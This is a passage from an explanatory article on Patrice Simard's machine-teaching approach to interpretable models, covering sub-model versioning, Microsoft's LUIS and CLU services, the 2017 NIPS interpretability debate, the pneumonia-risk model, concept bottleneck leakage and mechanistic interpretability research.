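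Suppose the recipe classifier subtracts five times the catering sub-model's score from the score of its other features, and accepts a page if the total is above zero. A recipe for party food gets 1 from the other features and a catering score of 0.1, so its total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and it passes. The teacher of the sub-model then notices that 30% of pages like this one are catering pages, and adjusts the scores to match. The party recipe now gets a more accurate catering score of 0.3, but its total falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the recipe classifier rejects it.

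Sculley and colleagues warn that teams working on a long chain of models can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They also describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. The owner cannot warn the people who run those systems of a change or find out what it will break. Simard's approach risks both problems because it encourages people to share sub-models and build on them.

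Simard and colleagues address the party recipe problem with fixed versions of sub-models. They call each taught concept a project and group projects into "solutions". Projects in the same solution train together. A project that uses a sub-model from another solution keeps a fixed version of it, as programmers do with each other's software packages, until its own teacher decides to update. The recipe classifier would keep receiving 0.1 until its teacher took the new version, retrained and checked the results. Sculley and colleagues recommend much the same for inputs that may change, but note that the old version can go stale and that someone has to maintain several versions at once.

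Fixed versions also preserve faults. If the catering sub-model has an error, every model that uses it keeps the error until someone updates that model. In a chain of four models with separate owners, a correction at the bottom needs three updates, one after another, to reach the top. Versioning doesn't protect projects that train together, since they all change at once. It also doesn't cover people who read a model's scores from a log file without registering as users, a problem for which Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access. Their paper draws on experience at Google but doesn't measure how much work these problems cause, so it leaves open whether a set of taught parts takes more work to maintain than one end-to-end model.

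### PICL and LUIS

Simard's group built the method into a tool called the Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL). When Simard described it to Microsoft Research in 2019, it worked only on text, classifying documents and extracting information from them. He said such a tool needs three things: an algorithm that fits the training set whenever it can, what the 2017 paper calls feature completeness, and an almost endless supply of unlabelled examples.

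The ideas reached more people through LUIS, a Microsoft service that let developers build models that identify what a user wants from a short message. Simard and colleagues write that LUIS follows the principles in their paper, and Microsoft named UPS, Progressive Insurance and Telefonica among the companies using it.

Microsoft has since shut LUIS down. It announced the retirement in 2022 and later postponed the final date. The website for building models closed on 31 October 2025, and the service stopped answering requests on 31 March 2026, according to the schedule in PeytonFraser's (2025) post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality*. Its replacement is conversational language understanding (CLU). According to Microsoft's *General availability* announcement, CLU runs on transformers, the type of neural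 network behind large language models, and is significantly more accurate than LUIS.

Customers could export their LUIS projects and import them into Microsoft's newer service, so their work remained usable after the algorithm changed. Simard and colleagues had hoped for this when they proposed a teaching language that does not depend on any particular algorithm, though an ordinary set of labelled examples would also have remained usable.

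CLU also has an option that needs no labels. The developer describes what each kind of request means, and a language model uses those descriptions to interpret requests. This is close to Simard's wish to put labelling instructions directly into the system, but the developer can inspect only the descriptions they wrote, not a hierarchy of taught parts. Microsoft plans to retire CLU too, on 31 March 2029, and tells customers to start new projects on the general-purpose models it offers through Foundry, its AI platform.

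## How the view compares with other interpretability research

Simard's method is one of several ways to make a model understandable. On 7 December 2017, the machine learning conference NIPS held a symposium in Long Beach, California, that brought together supporters and critics of these methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists Simard as one of the symposium's five organisers, along with Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research.

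The programme included a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. The official listing, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names the speakers but not their sides. A video recording exists, but the written accounts do not record what Simard said, so what follows covers only LeCun's and Caruana's arguments.

### The case for testing

LeCun argued in a 2017 debate that interpretability is not necessary. According to written accounts, his main point was that testing is what matters in the end, and he mentioned that people used aspirin until about 1970 without knowing how it worked. He held the same view in 2023, saying "Testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is" in a discussion that Cassan summarises in *AI in Healthcare*. He added that passengers trust a taxi driver without an explanation of how the driver's brain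 works, and that the explanations people give are "mostly rationalizations".

Testing can show how often a model makes errors, even if people cannot read the model. If it makes none on 10,000 cases picked at random from those it will be used on, its true error rate is very probably below 0.03%. But this holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. David Bau, then about to start a dissertation on interpretability, made this point in *In Code We Trust?* (2017), a blog post written days after the symposium. An input of just 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far too many to test, so people have to rely on a sample. The world then changes, sometimes because adversaries change it on purpose. Bau concluded that people need rules they can understand, as well as tests, to anticipate what a model will do in cases nobody tested.

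The comparison with human judgement is weaker. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, written for the same symposium, Lipton (2017) points out that people who doubt human explanations still ask others to explain themselves. Lipton is equally critical of researchers who call their models interpretable without defining the word or asking what the doctor in the title wants to know.

### The pneumonia model

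Caruana's reply to LeCun drew on a mid-1990s project, which Caruana (2017) describes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The team trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same records produced a rule anyone could read: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

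The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have denied them that care. The team assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use the network.

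More testing on old records would not have helped, since the asthmatics in those records had also received the extra care. A clinical trial of the kind LeCun recommends could have exposed the problem, but only by sending some asthmatics home and counting the deaths, and only if it included enough asthmatics for anyone to notice. The case is therefore a strong argument against relying on a test set but a weaker one against trials. It mainly shows that reading a model can reveal a danger before a trial puts anyone at risk.

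Caruana and others at Microsoft and Cornell later applied a more readable kind of model to the same data, the generalized additive model. It computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Each function can take any shape, but a person can graph it and see exactly how its input affects the score. The new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. It also showed that chest pain and heart disease "lowered" the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The rule-based model had missed both of these patterns.

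Caruana prefers to keep the asthma column, so that the effect stays visible, and then edit its graph. He advises against deleting the column because a model without it could pick up the same pattern from anything that goes along with asthma, such as an inhaler prescription. Whether the graph needs editing depends on how the model will be used. An insurer forecasting costs should keep the pattern, because asthmatics will go on getting the extra care.

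Under Simard's method, a doctor teaching a model which patients to admit would label the asthmatics "admit", so the model would have no reason to learn the dangerous rule. But it would also learn nothing about risk that the doctor did not know. If the labels were recorded deaths instead, naming the model's parts would not remove the pattern, and someone would still have to notice the odd weight on asthma. Simard and colleagues want a taught model to be correct for any example, just as a sorting function works on any list. The hospital's records could not support that, because they contained little about what happens to asthmatics who get ordinary care.

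### What people can read, and when

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced after training. Such an explanation might be a sentence or a similar past case, and it can be useful without describing the model's actual computation. A whole model is transparent if a person could work through every step in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own, and its training algorithm is transparent if people can prove how it will behave.

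Caruana's additive models have understandable parts. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for using models of this general kind in high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes that are explained later. In both cases, people restrict the model's form before training and read the result afterwards.

Simard and colleagues require less understanding of how each part works inside, but more work before training. A black-box part fails Lipton's test for understandable parts. The record of how it was taught is neither an account of how it works nor an explanation produced afterwards, so it doesn't fit well into either of Lipton's categories.

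Models that people can read directly do best when the data already comes in meaningful columns. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen such methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no questions. The comparison included no black-box models, so it does not show how much accuracy people give up for readability. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, mostly of additive models, as strong evidence that a trade-off between the two is not inevitable.

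A web page has no columns for "botanical garden" or "bonsai". An additive model could use word counts, but a person would then have thousands of graphs to read, and Lipton warns that a large enough linear model can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Simard's approach could reduce the number of graphs to twenty if teachers built twenty sub-models for a gardening classifier and an additive model combined their outputs. The graphs would be informative only if each sub-model detected the concept it was named after.

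### Concept bottleneck models

The closest thing to a test of Simard's idea comes from neural network research. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first predicts human-named concepts from an image, and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone. They tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, to predict the severity of arthritis, and on 11,788 bird photographs, to predict the species. The bird model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

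Koh and colleagues found that these models could be about as accurate as ordinary networks while also predicting the concepts well. They also found that the final answers improved when a person corrected the concepts by hand. For example, if the network misses a bone spur on an X-ray, a radiologist can change that value, and the second half then recomputes the grade. This supports Simard's claim that named parts let people intervene usefully, at least when the named concepts cover most of what matters.

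Unlike Simard's method, a concept bottleneck has one layer of concepts instead of a hierarchy. The concept labels usually come with the dataset, so no teacher looks for errors and adds what is missing. Developers can also train the two halves together, so training adjusts the first half to improve the final answer as well as to predict the concepts, while Simard's teachers train each part on its own labels.

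### When concepts carry hidden information

Later research found that these models have a weakness called leakage, where the output for a concept can contain information unrelated to it. In the following made-up example, one part detects bone spurs and no part detects the gap between the bones, but the right grade depends only on whether that gap is narrow. The four kinds of X-ray (with or without spurs, and with or without a narrow gap) are equally common.

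| Bone spurs | Narrow gap | Output of the "bone spurs" part | Right grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 | mild |
| no | yes | 0.10 | severe |
| yes | no | 0.90 | mild |
| yes | yes | 0.99 | severe |

If anything above 0.5 counts as "spurs present", the part is right every time. But the second half of the network can also get every grade right, by outputting "severe" at 0.10 and 0.99 and "mild" at the other two values. Someone looking at the concepts would think the model grades knees by their bone spurs, when it is using the gap.

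*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the output gives about the answer beyond what the true concept gives:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the true concept and ĉ is the part's output. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only whether there are spurs still has to guess between two equally likely grades, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who also knows the part's output has no uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

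Leakage can also spoil corrections by hand. Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray of the third kind, confirms the spurs that the model had already detected, and sets the value to exactly 1. The closest value the second half was trained on is 0.99, so it may well change its answer from "mild", which was correct, to "severe".

Rounding the output to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but the model could then only guess the grade. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no values can still leak in models with many concepts, though less.

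Simard's parts can leak too, because each one passes a number to the model above it. Training them separately means that leakage is no longer rewarded, but it can still happen. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage when the concept half had finished training before the other half began. A part's confidence can depend on things other than its concept. For example, a botanical garden part might be more confident about pages that list opening hours, and the gardening model could learn to use that.

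Accuracy on the final task does not reveal whether a model's concept predictions contain information beyond the concepts themselves. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. A simple classifier given only these should do badly. If it does better with the model's predicted concepts than with the true ones, the predictions must contain extra information. The test repeats this comparison with more and more concepts and averages the gaps.

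### Is some leakage useful?

Most researchers in the field want to get rid of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is often a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the named concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. In experiments on the bird photographs, removing concepts hurt accuracy most in the models that leaked least.

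Espinosa Zarlenga allows some leakage but also trains the model to answer well when someone has filled in all the true concepts, so that corrections still work. Critics object that a person can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts could never fully explain the answer.

That reply is reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections. It works less well for Simard's method, in which the teacher is supposed to find and name missing features by noticing when the model cannot fit a training example. If information about scales leaks in through the "green" or "four-legged" parts, the model fits the example and the teacher doesn't learn that a feature is missing.

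Researchers have also started to bring named concepts into language models. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that developers should design concepts into these models instead of looking for them afterwards, which is close to Simard's position. Shani lists existing attempts, including concept bottlenecks, links to databases of human knowledge, and training that treats different wordings of an idea as one target. In many of them, the concepts come from the model itself rather than from a teacher. Shani also warns that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned, and notes that no shared benchmark exists for comparing the designs. So it remains unclear whether named concepts can organise a general language model as well as they do a bird classifier.

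### Concepts found after training

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a finished network and try to work out what it computes, instead of building one from human-taught parts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike the features that Simard's teachers choose, these are patterns that researchers find and then name by looking at what makes each one active.

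Shani reports that only a fraction of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Those that do are mainly the ones that matter most to the model's function. A name for a feature that may not reappear is a poor basis for maintaining a model over several years.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the network itself easier to read by training small language models with most weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. They could then trace the few neurons and connections behind simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation. Forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable, and keeping larger models readable remained difficult.

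Two publications suggest that ordinary networks may be more readable than researchers had thought. The usual view was that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. These findings weaken the claim by Simard and colleagues that large models are hard to interpret. But a model can have millions of neurons, and knowing what each one does is not enough to explain how they produce an answer together.

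Searching a trained network can reveal concepts that no teacher thought to name, such as the "clans" missing from the video games classifier. A network trained on enough gaming pages might well learn what the word means, and a researcher could find that meaning in the network. People found the extra risk factors in the pneumonia data in a similar way, by reading a model that had learned something they had not asked about.

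A taught part has a different advantage, which is that someone has stated what it is for. If the botanical garden part responds to car parks, a person can show with a few examples that it is wrong. Nobody has stated what a neuron is for, so researchers can describe one that responds to car parks, but they need some other standard to judge whether the network ought to be using it.

Researchers can also combine the methods by looking inside a named part to see what it responds to. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using maps of which areas of an image influence each concept's prediction. They found that a part can predict its concept accurately while relying on other things in the image. The bird dataset may encourage this, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. If the wings are hidden in a photograph,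 the label still gives their colour, and the "wing colour" part can predict it correctly only by using the rest of the bird.
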